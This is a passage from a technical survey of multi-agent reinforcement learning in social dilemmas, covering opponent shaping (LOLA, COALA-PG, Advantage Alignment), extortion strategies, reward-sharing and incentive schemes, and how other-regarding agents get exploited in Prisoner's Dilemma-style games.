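2. If the step is small, the agent's return afterwards is about V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. The agent changes θ₁ in the direction that raises this quantity, which is

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is what an ordinary learner follows. The second multiplies how much the agent gains from a change in the partner's policy by how much the agent's own policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. (Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term, for the effect of θ₁ on ∂V₁/∂θ₂.)

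To see why this leads to tit-for-tat, suppose that two agents repeat the 5, 3, 1, 0 game indefinitely. The partner cooperates with probability q in every round. The agent cooperates with probability c if the partner cooperated in the last round and d if it defected, so its overall rate of cooperation is p = qc + (1 − q)d. The partner's average payoff is 1 + 4p − q − pq, and the slope of this in q is

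(c − d)(4 − q) − (1 + p).

If the agent ignores the partner's moves, c equals d and the slope is negative, so the partner learns to defect. Under tit-for-tat, c is 1, d is 0 and the slope is 3 − 2q, so the partner learns to cooperate. If c, d and q all start at 0.5 and η is 0.1, the LOLA update has the following parts.

| Agent's probability of cooperating | Ordinary term | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
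| After the partner cooperated (c) | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| After the partner defected (d) | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

An ordinary learner lowers both c and d, while the LOLA agent raises c and lowers d. To do this, the LOLA agent must be able to respond to past moves. If it couldn't, the extra term would push it even faster towards defection in this game, because a partner gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and only 1 by defecting against a defector.

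Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one agent defects. Over 50 training runs, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, while ordinary learners did so 21% of the time and averaged −1.98. A selfish owner also has a reason to choose LOLA. Against an ordinary learner, switching from ordinary learning to LOLA raised an agent's average from −1.99 to −1.28 and its partner's from −1.99 to −1.54. Against a LOLA agent, the same switch raised the agent's average from −1.54 to −1.04.

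These results assume that each agent can read its partner's policy settings and calculate returns exactly. When the agents had to estimate the gradients of their returns from sampled games, they played tit-for-tat 66% of the time. In Coins, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's settings, and about 60% of the time when they had to infer the settings from behaviour.

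Another fault is that two LOLA agents mispredict each other, because each assumes that the other will take an ordinary learning step. Foerster and colleagues tried an agent that correctly expects its partner to use LOLA, but it earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that a plain LOLA agent earned. They took this as a sign that LOLA is hard to exploit, but acknowledged that they had not tested it against an adversary that searches more widely for weaknesses.

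### Extortion and cooperation

Looking further ahead can make outcomes worse. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), LOLA agents anticipated many of their partner's learning steps instead of a few. Pairs of these agents earned little, but an ordinary learner trained against one of the resulting policies learned to cooperate on unfair terms.

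Such a policy is a form of extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2012. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, suppose an agent cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating with a defector, 7/26 after defecting against a cooperator, and never after mutual defection. Whatever the partner does, the agent's long-run average exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does. A partner that always cooperates earns 1.91, the most it can get against this agent, while the agent earns 3.73. A partner that always defects earns only 1, the return it could guarantee itself against any agent. Extortion therefore produces a large payoff gap without pushing the partner below that guaranteed return.

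Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG, a different way to train agents that account for their partner's learning. The agent plays a long series of episodes with a partner that updates its policy between them. The agent remembers everything since the first episode, changes its own policy only after the series ends, and aims for the highest total return across the series. This makes the partner's learning part of how the environment responds, so the agent doesn't need to know the partner's settings or have a formula for its updates.

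Learners usually update after a batch of games played in parallel, so an action in one game slightly changes how the partner later plays in all of them. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. It sums these credits instead of averaging them, because the average would shrink towards zero as the batch grew.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, learning-aware agents extorted ordinary learners. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative, since each now faced a partner that rewarded cooperation. Agents also learned to cooperate in a mixed pool of ordinary and learning-aware agents, but those in a pool of only learning-aware agents ended in mutual defection. No agent in that pool changed its policy during a series, so none could observe its own behaviour teaching the others.

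Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's success in the same way. A LOLA agent simulates an ordinary learner that starts from the real partner's current policy. After one learning step, the simulated learner is still close to that policy, so the agent is in effect training against a learner and another extorter at once. After many steps, the resemblance to the real partner is gone, and the agent learns to extort because it is in effect training against only a learner.

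They also tested COALA-PG in a small two-player version of Clean Up. Agents trained with earlier methods left all the cleaning to an ordinary learner, which cleaned too little. COALA-PG agents did some of the cleaning, though less than their partners, and got their partners to fire the freezing beam less often. Their reward was about 60% higher than with the earlier methods, and the ordinary learner's was about 40% higher. COALA-PG agents cleaned 38% of the time when their training pool included other learning-aware agents, and 17% when it contained only ordinary learners.

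An agent trained this way needs to practise on many learning partners that resemble the ones it will meet later. If every designer adopted the method, the ordinary learners it depends on would disappear. An ordinary learner's owner may also object to the terms, even if the learner earns more than before. Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators lost very little to a partner trained to steer others, which shows that an agent can resist being steered.

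### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a small change in an ordinary learning rule. Many learning algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, A, which is the expected return after the action minus the average expected return in that situation. Duque and colleagues assume that the partner is learning to maximise its own return, and that it chooses actions more often the higher their expected return. An agent can then influence its partner by changing what the partner's actions are worth. From these assumptions they derive a replacement for the agent's own advantage:

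A₁ now + βγ × (discounted sum of A₁ so far) × A₂ now,

where A₁ is the agent's advantage, A₂ is the partner's, and β reflects how strongly the partner's choices follow expected returns.

Suppose that βγ is 0.5 and that an action lowers the agent's return by 1 and raises its partner's by 1.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the result is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.5, so the action becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the result is −2.5 and the action becomes less likely. The agent thus acts as if it gave its partner's gains a weight that rises when the game has gone well for the agent and turns negative when it has gone badly. This resembles the extra reward that Zhou and colleagues built into their Reciprocators, but Duque and colleagues derive it from the agent's own return. They also prove that the LOLA update contains the same kind of product.

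In a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a version of Coins where an agent loses 3 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors could not exploit them. The method still requires estimates of the partner's advantages, and therefore of the partner's rewards.

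Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so the method does not disturb agents that have reached a good one. But because mutual defection is also an equilibrium, the extra term does not push agents away from it either.

For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula that adds up the product over all the other agents. Each product contains the same sum of the agent's own past advantages, so the formula does not record who caused them. An agent that one co-player has harmed will turn against all of them, which is the problem of blame again. (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models, which a later section covers.)

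### Handing over a share of the reward

Agents can also change what they earn. If two agents agree to give each other 40% of whatever they receive, each ends up with 0.6 × own + 0.4 × other's, which is the objective of an agent with λ = 0.4. The agreement therefore creates the same incentives as λ = 0.4 but changes the agents' earnings. The table shows the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, with the agent's amount first and its partner's second.

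| Outcome | What agents with λ = 0.4 maximise | What agents with λ = 0.4 receive | What agents sharing 40% receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A cooperator that meets a defector now gets 2 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting too. The defector gets 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. If the agents share slightly more than 40%, cooperating gives an agent a strictly higher return whatever its partner does.

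*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* asks how large the share has to be in a game too complex to solve on paper. Its authors, Willis and colleagues, let each of n agents keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others, so that it ends up with

s × own + (1 − s) × average of the others'.

The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game it is 0.6. This test is stricter than Apt and Schäfer's, which requires only that the best outcome be an equilibrium. In the 5, 4, 3, 0 game, agents have to hand over 20% to pass Apt and Schäfer's test and 60% to pass this one.

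To estimate the level, Willis and colleagues trained agents in three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. They started with a single agent and added others one at a time, so that the agents learned the game before facing a full group. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four managed the apples well, but the harvest collapsed with five or more. Starting from the selfish policies of the full group, the researchers lowered s in steps and trained for another 9,000 episodes at each step, with five independent runs. Their estimate was the largest s at which the group's total was not significantly worse than the best total found. Starting from selfish policies makes the test demanding because the agents have to unlearn them.

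In Commons Harvest with seven agents, the total was 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the estimated level lies between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, also with seven agents, it lies between 0.25 and 0.29. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent values one of its own apples as much as 2.5 apples for any one co-player in Commons Harvest, and 2 in Clean Up. Agents therefore have to give away about 70% or more of their rewards, but they do not need to divide them equally, which would mean s = 1/7.

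In a recorded game of Clean Up, one agent trained with transfers cleaned full-time. Other-regarding groups also produced specialists, but some of these earned nothing. At s = 0.25, a cleaner that picks no apples receives an eighth of each co-player's harvest. If the other six harvest equally, the cleaner ends up with 86% as much as each of them.

In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, transfers slightly lowered the total reward. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, which give 1 to the eater, green ones, which give 2 divided among everyone, and blue ones, which give 3 divided among everyone else. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a selfish agent does better by eating green ones because it shares the reward when others eat the new ones. Agents that started in a full group did not learn this and ate almost nothing but red. The game is not a social dilemma under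 Willis and colleagues' definition, so a poor result for selfish learners does not prove that their interests conflict.

The estimates also depend on the learning algorithm. When Willis and colleagues started from policies trained alone, which had no selfish behavior to unlearn, agents that kept a slightly larger share than the estimate also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. In Commons Harvest, even the best group of seven gathered less than one trained agent gathered alone.

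### Who would sign

An agreement to share rewards has to bind both agents. If only one agent hands over part of its reward, the recipient gains a stake in the giver's return, but the giver's incentives do not change, because it only keeps a smaller part of whatever it earns. In the 5, 4, 3, 0 game with a share just over 60%, two bound agents cooperate and earn 4 each. If only one is bound, both still do best by defecting. The partner then gets its own 3 plus about 1.8 from the bound agent, which keeps about 1.2.

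Each agent would therefore prefer an agreement that binds only the other, so the contract should take effect only if both sign. Someone also has to enforce the contract and check what the agents earn. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a share of their profits to discourage overfishing, but a country could then gain by under-reporting its catch.

### Paying for particular actions

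Yang and colleagues let agents learn which actions to reward in other agents. Besides its ordinary policy, each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs the reward to send to each of them.

1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its own reward plus any incentives from others.
2. The recipients update their policies using that total.
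3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver traces how its incentives altered the recipients' updates, and how the new policies affected the reward it got from the environment. It then adjusts the incentive function to raise that reward, minus a cost for the amount it gave away.

An agent that rewards another has to consider how the recipient will behave after its learning update, because the reward rarely has an effect within the same episode. If giving a reward were just another action, the giver would lose reward immediately and benefit many updates later, if at all. LOLA also looks beyond the partner's next update, but it has to predict that update and can influence it only through its own play. Yang and colleagues' method waits for the actual update and uses a separate channel to influence it, so the agent's ordinary policy doesn't have to serve that purpose.

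Yang and colleagues prove that two agents that can reward each other converge to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used. In that game, defecting always earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, so the reward for cooperating only has to exceed any reward for defecting by more than 1. Yang and colleagues also report that their agents consistently found the best outcome in Escape Room and a nearly ideal division of labour in a small version of Clean Up. The method needs both a model of how recipients learn and a way to transfer reward.

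An agent that rewards others while maximizing its own return will also try to give them as little as possible. In his master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) examined what happens to the agents that accept these rewards. He measured exploitation as how much less an agent earned, including the rewards, than it would have earned as an independent learner, counting zero if it earned more.

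He used a two-player Escape Room with a reward of 1.1 for leaving through the open door, instead of 10. Independent learners in this game stay where they are and get 0. With learned incentives, one agent transferred reward to the other for pulling the lever. It later stopped the transfers, but the other agent kept pulling. The first agent kept the reward for leaving, and the second ended with less than the 0 it would have earned by refusing from the start. The game is a severe test because pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1, so only a transfer between 1 and 1.1 leaves both agents better off.

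Chelărescu then gave the agents an action for rejecting payments. Exploitation stopped, but so did cooperation, and both agents stayed put and got a return of 0. In Clean Up, the agent that collected apples and paid its partner to clean finished at −60, while the partner got +100. Two independent learners would have got 5 each. When the payer tried to reduce its payments, the partner stopped cleaning. The two games are small, but they show that payments can leave either the payer or the recipient worse off than if they had never interacted, even though both agents are trying only to maximise their own returns.

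### Incentives when rewards change

An incentive that is large enough to change an agent's behavior may become too small if the game's payoffs grow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues capped each payment at 3, which easily outweighs the gain of 1 from defecting. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, that gain would be 10 and no permitted payment would outweigh it, even though the dilemma would otherwise be the same.

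Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, avoid fixed amounts by having agents exchange the differences between their rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the result. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts its reply from its own reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly defects against a cooperator in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. It reports 5, the cooperator replies 0 − 5 = −5, and after the exchange the defector has 0 and the cooperator has 5. This swaps the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Multiplying all rewards by ten or adding a constant does not change this.

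Altmann and colleagues compared their method, DRIVE, with several others in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of Coins, and a Harvest game with twelve agents, using 20 runs each. With stable rewards, DRIVE was among the most cooperative methods in every game. They then changed the rewards during training, for example by multiplying them by 10 or more, or shrinking them gradually. DRIVE's cooperation hardly fell, apart from brief dips when rewards neared zero. With Yang and colleagues' learned incentives, cooperation persisted in four-player Coins but fell clearly in the other games.

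DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards truthfully and adjusting the rewards they learn from. A defector has to subtract its own penalty, so in a two-player game a defector that ignores all messages keeps its reward of 5. Altmann and colleagues argue that a defector gains little by keeping silent, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but they acknowledge that false replies are a weakness. If both agents cooperate and earn 3, one can falsely claim that its average reward is 0 and reply with −3, which raises its own reward to 6 and cuts the honest agent's to 0.

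## How far other-regarding agents are exploited

Reward transfers compensate an agent that cooperates when its partner does not. An agent that values its partner's return but receives no transfers goes uncompensated, and its loss to a selfish partner depends on the game and the partner's behavior.

### Fixed concern in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin and colleagues paired agents whose weights on each other never change. The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Unlike reinforcement learners, they do not find a policy by trial and error. In each round, an agent estimates the probability q that its partner will cooperate, works out the weighted sum of payoffs for each of its two actions, and usually takes the better one. (Active inference, the theory from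 neuroscience behind the design, can add a bonus for actions that reveal something about the partner.)

On that weighted sum, cooperating beats defecting by

D = 5λ − 1 − q.

The choice is slightly random. At the usual setting, an agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4D)), which is 50% at D = 0, 88% at D = 0.5 and 98% at D = 1.

The agents predict each other in one of two ways. The simpler method assumes that the partner mostly picks whichever action gives it the higher reward, given how often the agent has cooperated so far. The other method also learns from the partner's moves, by keeping a running estimate of how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how much it reciprocates, how random it is and how large its λ is. The table gives the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated, averaged over 20 runs.

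| λ of both agents | With a learned model of the partner | With the simpler prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| 0.40 | 0.530 | 0.285 |
| 0.50 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 0.70 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

When two agents are strongly concerned for each other (λ = 0.7), they also soon return to mutual cooperation after one defects by chance, whereas two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating.

The simple threshold of λ = 0.4 assumes that the partner is certain to cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues calculate a slightly higher weight, 0.420, at which their agents are indifferent between the two actions. They put the partner's chance of cooperating at 0.881 if the agent cooperates and 0.998 if it defects. The formula gives these values for a partner with λ = 0.5, which has more reason to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator because doing so adds more to the pair's total. Cooperating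 then brings the agent 2.64 on average and its partner 3.24, while defecting brings the agent 4.99 and its partner almost nothing. The weighted sum of the two returns is the same for both actions at λ = 0.42.

The calculation is approximate. The players move simultaneously, so the partner can react only to the agent's past moves. Even at λ = 0.42, each agent cooperates at random about half the time, so both cooperate in only about a quarter of rounds. The calculated curve is steepest at λ = 0.451, where both cooperate in four rounds out of nine.

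When an agent with λ = 0.6 met a partner with λ = 0, the agent cooperated and the partner defected throughout. The partner earned 5 points more per round, and over the whole game the agent earned 100 points less than it could have guaranteed itself.

This exploitation is not a loss under the agent's own objective. When the agent puts weight λ = 0.6 on its partner's return, mutual cooperation scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3, and cooperating with a defector also scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3. With any larger weight, the agent scores higher when its partner exploits it than when both cooperate.

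Even a partly selfish partner can exploit an other-regarding agent. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent at λ = 0.3 with one at 0.7, both cooperated in only 12% to 14% of rounds. According to the formula, the agent at 0.7 cooperates almost every time, so the agent at 0.3 must have defected against it in most of the other rounds.

### Why better predictions do not protect the agent

An agent can recognise a defector and still fail to protect itself. Albarracin and colleagues had an agent with λ = 0.6 play against several fixed strategies, and it cooperated in at least 97% of rounds against every one. Against a partner that always defected, its predictions were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.001, yet it kept cooperating and earned nothing.

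The prediction affects the decision only through q, which lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.6, D is therefore between 1 and 2. It is largest when the agent expects defection, so the more accurately the agent predicts defection, the more certain it is to cooperate. This is because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by only 1 and raises its partner's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 3.

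Predicting the other agent was not enough to produce cooperation either. Two agents with λ = 0 that modelled each other almost never cooperated in the same round, while two with λ = 0.6 and the same kind of model both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

When λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent's expectations about its partner affect its behavior. Albarracin and colleagues report that when the partner's weight was fixed at 0.7, an agent at λ = 0.2 reached mutual cooperation 49% of the time in one experiment and 2% in another. They don't comment on the difference. The formula gives 50% if the agent expects its partner to defect and 2% if it expects its partner to cooperate, so a difference in the agent's expectations would explain both results.

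Their conclusion about prediction does not hold in every Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, D is 5λ − 3 + 2q. With the same randomness, an agent at λ = 0.4 would cooperate 98% of the time if it expected cooperation and 2% of the time if it expected defection, so recognising a defector would protect it. A weight that makes an agent favour cooperation in the first case and defection in the second exists only when R + P is greater than T + S, which is not true of any of the three sets of payoffs that Albarracin and colleagues tried.

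### Planning further ahead

Most of these agents consider only the current round. When Albarracin and colleagues let an agent plan further ahead, the effect depended on how its partner responded. Against tit-for-tat, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the cooperation rate of an agent with λ = 0.3 from 47% to 95% and its average payoff from 2.37 to 2.93. Cooperating now lowers the agent's weighted objective by at most 0.5, while the partner's cooperation in the next round raises it by at least 1.5.

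In pairs with equal weights, planning slightly reduced cooperation near the threshold. At λ = 0.4, mutual cooperation fell from 53% to 46% when one agent planned three rounds ahead, because neither agent responded much to the other's last move, so cooperating now did little to increase cooperation later.

Planning over a longer horizon does not change how the agent acts against a partner that always defects. Its actions cannot affect the partner's next move, so it compares the same payoffs in every planned round, and with λ = 0.6 it cooperates in all of them.

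### Learners with different moral rewards

The partners in those experiments followed fixed objectives and decision rules. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) had both partners learn by trial and error, using Q-learning. Each agent estimated the return from cooperating and from defecting after every possible pair of last moves, and updated those estimates as it played. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, starting with random moves and gradually relying more on what the agents had learned. The researchers repeated each pairing 100 times.

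A selfish learner maximised its own payoff, and the five other types had rewards based on moral theories. The last column shows what happened by the end of training when each played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a selfish learner.

| Type | Reward in each round | Result with a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | It cooperates, the selfish learner defects |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | It cooperates, the selfish learner defects |
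| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | It cooperates, the selfish learner defects |
| Equality | 1 minus the payoff difference divided by the payoff sum | Both defect |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness | It cooperates, the selfish learner defects |

In every run, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed learners cooperated with one another, and a selfish learner exploited them.

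The utilitarian reward is the weighted sum with λ = 0.5. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an agent cooperates with anyone at a weight of one third, well below 0.5. The kindness reward ignores the partner's behaviour. The mixed reward includes some concern for equality, but not enough to protect the agent, because against a defector it gives 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting. Tennant and colleagues found that the mixed agent became more defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

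The agent with the deontological reward never retaliated, although the reward is meant to represent conditional cooperation. The reward penalizes defecting against a cooperator but does not reward defecting against a defector. Learned values start at 0, and both actions stay at 0 after the opponent defects, so the agent's choice then depends on how the program breaks ties. The result is therefore weak evidence about conditional norms, and Tennant and colleagues leave norms that call for punishing defectors to future work.

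The equality learner protected itself from defectors because defecting in return gives equal payoffs, but it also cooperated less with other moral learners. Two equality learners ended in mutual defection in half the runs, since their reward is just as high when both earn 2 as when both earn 3. Equality learners also exploited the other moral types in 15% to 20% of runs, though this exploitation disappeared with longer training.

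In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn a total of 6 per round, a defector and a cooperator earn 5, and two defectors earn 4. When a selfish learner played a utilitarian one, the selfish learner earned 4 and the utilitarian learner earned 1. When it played an equality learner, each earned 2. The exploited utilitarian learner thus raised the pair's total by 1 compared with the equality learner, but earned 1 less itself.

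Tennant and colleagues also used a Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma (often called Chicken), in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The bottom rows show how the two parts of the definition of exploitation apply to an agent that always cooperates.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Payoff for defecting alone | 4 | 5 | 4 |
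| Payoff if both defect | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff for cooperating alone | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Runs in which a selfish learner defected against a cooperative type | 100% | 56–57% | up to 43% |
| Partner's gain from defecting | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Agent's shortfall from its guaranteed payoff | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Tennant and colleagues call all three results exploitation, but only the Prisoner's Dilemma fits both parts of the definition. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a lone cooperator earns 2, which is the most it could have guaranteed itself. It could do better only if its refusal to volunteer made its partner volunteer instead. In the Stag Hunt, the selfish learner harms its partner but also makes a mistake, because it earns 4 when it could have earned 5.

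The mistake probably comes from early training. Against a partner that moves at random, both actions average 3 in the Stag Hunt, and the same is true in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A selfish learner therefore gets little early evidence for either action and may settle on one before its partner's behaviour has become clear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting averages 3 and cooperating 2 against the same random partner, so selfish learners consistently choose to defect. (A later section covers moral learners that choose their partners.)

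### Why an altruist's threat may fail

In economics, Bernheim and Stark (1988) raise the same worry in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*. They argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements that depend on the threat of punishment, because an altruist may be very reluctant to punish betrayal. They add that an altruist who expects to be exploited may act badly beforehand to discourage it, which can leave everyone worse off.

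An agent's threat to defect fails if the agent gives enough weight to its partner's return. Suppose that an agent playing the 5, 3, 1, 0 game tells a selfish partner that it will cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in every round after that. Once the partner starts defecting, carrying out the threat is worth 1 per round on the agent's own objective, while continuing to cooperate is worth 5λ. If λ is above 1/5, the agent does better by continuing to cooperate.

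If λ is below 0.2, the agent does better by carrying out the threat. The partner can then expect 1 per round after a betrayal instead of 3, so it has reason to cooperate if it cares enough about the future. If λ is above 0.2, the agent does better by giving in. The partner can then expect 5 per round after a betrayal, so the threat gives it no reason to cooperate.

A patient agent might still punish if giving in would lose the partner's future cooperation. But the prospect of future cooperation gives the agent a reason to punish only if mutual cooperation is worth more to it than being exploited, which requires 3 > 5λ, or λ < 0.6.

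Povey (2011), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, separates three other effects of altruism on an agreement. An altruist is less tempted to harm others, which helps cooperation. It is also less willing to punish them, and it suffers less from some punishments, such as a fine that goes to other people, because it values what they receive. These last two effects hinder cooperation.

*Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) shows that whether altruism helps or hinders cooperation depends on the costs of cooperating, for two players who put the same weight λ on each other's returns. In every round, each player chooses a gift of size a, which is worth a to the other player and costs the giver c(a). Without an agreement, each increases its gift until the marginal cost, c′(a), reaches λ/(1 − λ). Selfish players therefore give nothing, but altruists keep giving even after an agreement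 breaks down, so the threat of a breakdown deters them less.

If a gift costs a², altruism always makes an agreement easier to sustain. If it costs a⁴, small gifts cost almost nothing, and even slightly altruistic players keep giving each other a lot after a betrayal. In this case, selfish players need a discount factor of at least 0.25 to sustain the gift with the highest joint benefit. Players with λ = 0.2 must be more patient, with a discount factor of at least about 0.37. Nakao concludes that cooperation can be hardest at moderate levels of altruism, where punishment is already weak but the players' interests still differ. He also points to studies of group lending, in which borrowers with close social ties were more likely to default.

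A learning partner defects now and then while exploring and learns from what happens next, so it does not need to reason about whether a threat of punishment is credible. A designer can make the punishment dependable by having a fixed rule, rather than the altruistic objective, determine when the agent punishes. Lerer and Peysakhovich's conditional agent switches from its cooperative policy to its selfish one according to such a rule.

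### When exploitation is severe, mild or absent

How much a partner gains by exploiting an agent poorly predicts how much the agent loses. In the 5, 4, 3, 0 game, a defector gains only 1 by exploiting a cooperator, but the cooperator earns 0 when it could have guaranteed itself 3 by defecting. That loss per round is three times as large as in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, though in the 5, 4, 3, 0 game an agent can prevent it by placing a suitable fixed weight on its partner's return.

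A partner that also cares about the agent's return stops exploiting it only if it gives that return enough weight for the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weight must be at least 0.4. A partner's ability to learn can help or harm the agent. In games that reward greed, such as Coins, a learning partner can discover how to exploit an unconditional cooperator. In a Stag Hunt, it has a reason to cooperate, so the agent's losses should be temporary if the partner keeps exploring for long enough.

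Being able to stop cooperating limits an agent's loss in all of these cases. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent that stops cooperating for good after its partner has defected k times falls at most k points below the total it could guarantee by always defecting, however long the game lasts.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting an agent lower its λ when its partner does not reciprocate, but they have not tested this. Under their decision formula, an agent that lowered λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would still cooperate with a known defector in 88% of rounds. It would cooperate in half of rounds at λ = 0.2 and in 12% at λ = 0.1.

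## Whether an agent can tell how others are doing

An agent can weigh its partner's return only if it has some way of knowing what that return is. In most experiments so far, the simulator gives each agent all the others' rewards. Real agents rarely have this information. A reward is a private signal in one agent's training, and Mohamed and colleagues point out that rival car makers have no reason to tell one another their vehicles' objectives. An agent that can't see another's rewards can judge the other's situation by its own experience, or infer the other's goals from its actions.

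### Swapping places

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had an agent imagine changing places with another to keep it from harming bystanders that its reward function does not account for. The agent trains two neural networks. One estimates the return of each action from the agent's own rewards, as in ordinary Q-learning, and the other chooses the agent's actions.

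1. After each move, the agent constructs an imaginary state in which it stands in the other's position and the other stands in its own.
2. It uses the first network to estimate the most it could earn from there.
3. It trains the second network towards (1 − λ) × the value of its real position + λ × the value of the imagined one.

The agent never needs to see the other's rewards. (Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, the conditional method described earlier, swaps the two players' actions for the same reason.)

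In the first test, a robot earns 1 for every step it stays in working order, in a room with a cat that wanders at random. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right injures the other. The episode ends if the robot is injured, and the cat leaves the room if it is injured. Selfish robots injured the cat more often, which made it easier for them to survive because the cat was the only danger. Robots with a higher λ learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. They learned from their own collisions which positions were dangerous, so they rated those positions as bad for the cat too.

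In the second test, a robot and a simulated human who moves at random collect nine batteries. Each agent's first battery is worth 1 to it, and each further one is worth 0.1 less. The nine are worth 5.4 in total if one agent takes them all, and 7.4 if one takes five and the other four. Shares were most equal at λ = 0.5, and at λ = 0.75 the robot took fewer than the human.

These were small demonstrations, with five runs per setting and bystanders that never learned. Bussmann and colleagues also wrote the position-swapping code by hand, and it worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat. More fundamentally, the robot estimates what it would gain itself in the other's place. This is useful for recognizing injuries, which are bad for most agents, but a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall would wrongly conclude that a cat wants to do the same. One variant they suggest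 counts only negative rewards, which would avoid this mistake.

### A reward model learned from experience

Mohamed and colleagues applied the idea to groups in which every agent learns. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then feeds the other agents' observations and actions into the model and treats the predictions as their rewards. If an agent only cleaned, its model would soon lose the ability to predict the reward for eating an apple, so each agent stores its own rewarded steps and keeps training the model on them.

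During training, each agent still receives every other agent's view of the game, which is more than one car could detect about another in traffic.

An agent can add the social term, computed from these estimates, to its reward, as Hughes and colleagues did with true rewards. It can instead leave its reward unchanged and change its policy update. For each other agent, it calculates how much better the step turned out than its own value estimate predicted, then adds the average of these scores to its own advantage. If the agent strips a patch of apples, the others' positions get worse, their scores fall, and the agent becomes less likely to do it again.

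Benevolent agents, which value the others' average outcome, were more reliable with the second method, which changes the policy update. But averaging weakens the signal in larger groups, and in Escape Room this method failed completely with twelve agents. Inequity-averse agents did much better with the first method, which changes the reward. When the penalty for being ahead is part of an agent's reward, the agent earns more by closing the gap. In the policy update, being ahead only changes how much the others' scores count, so the lead itself isn't penalized.

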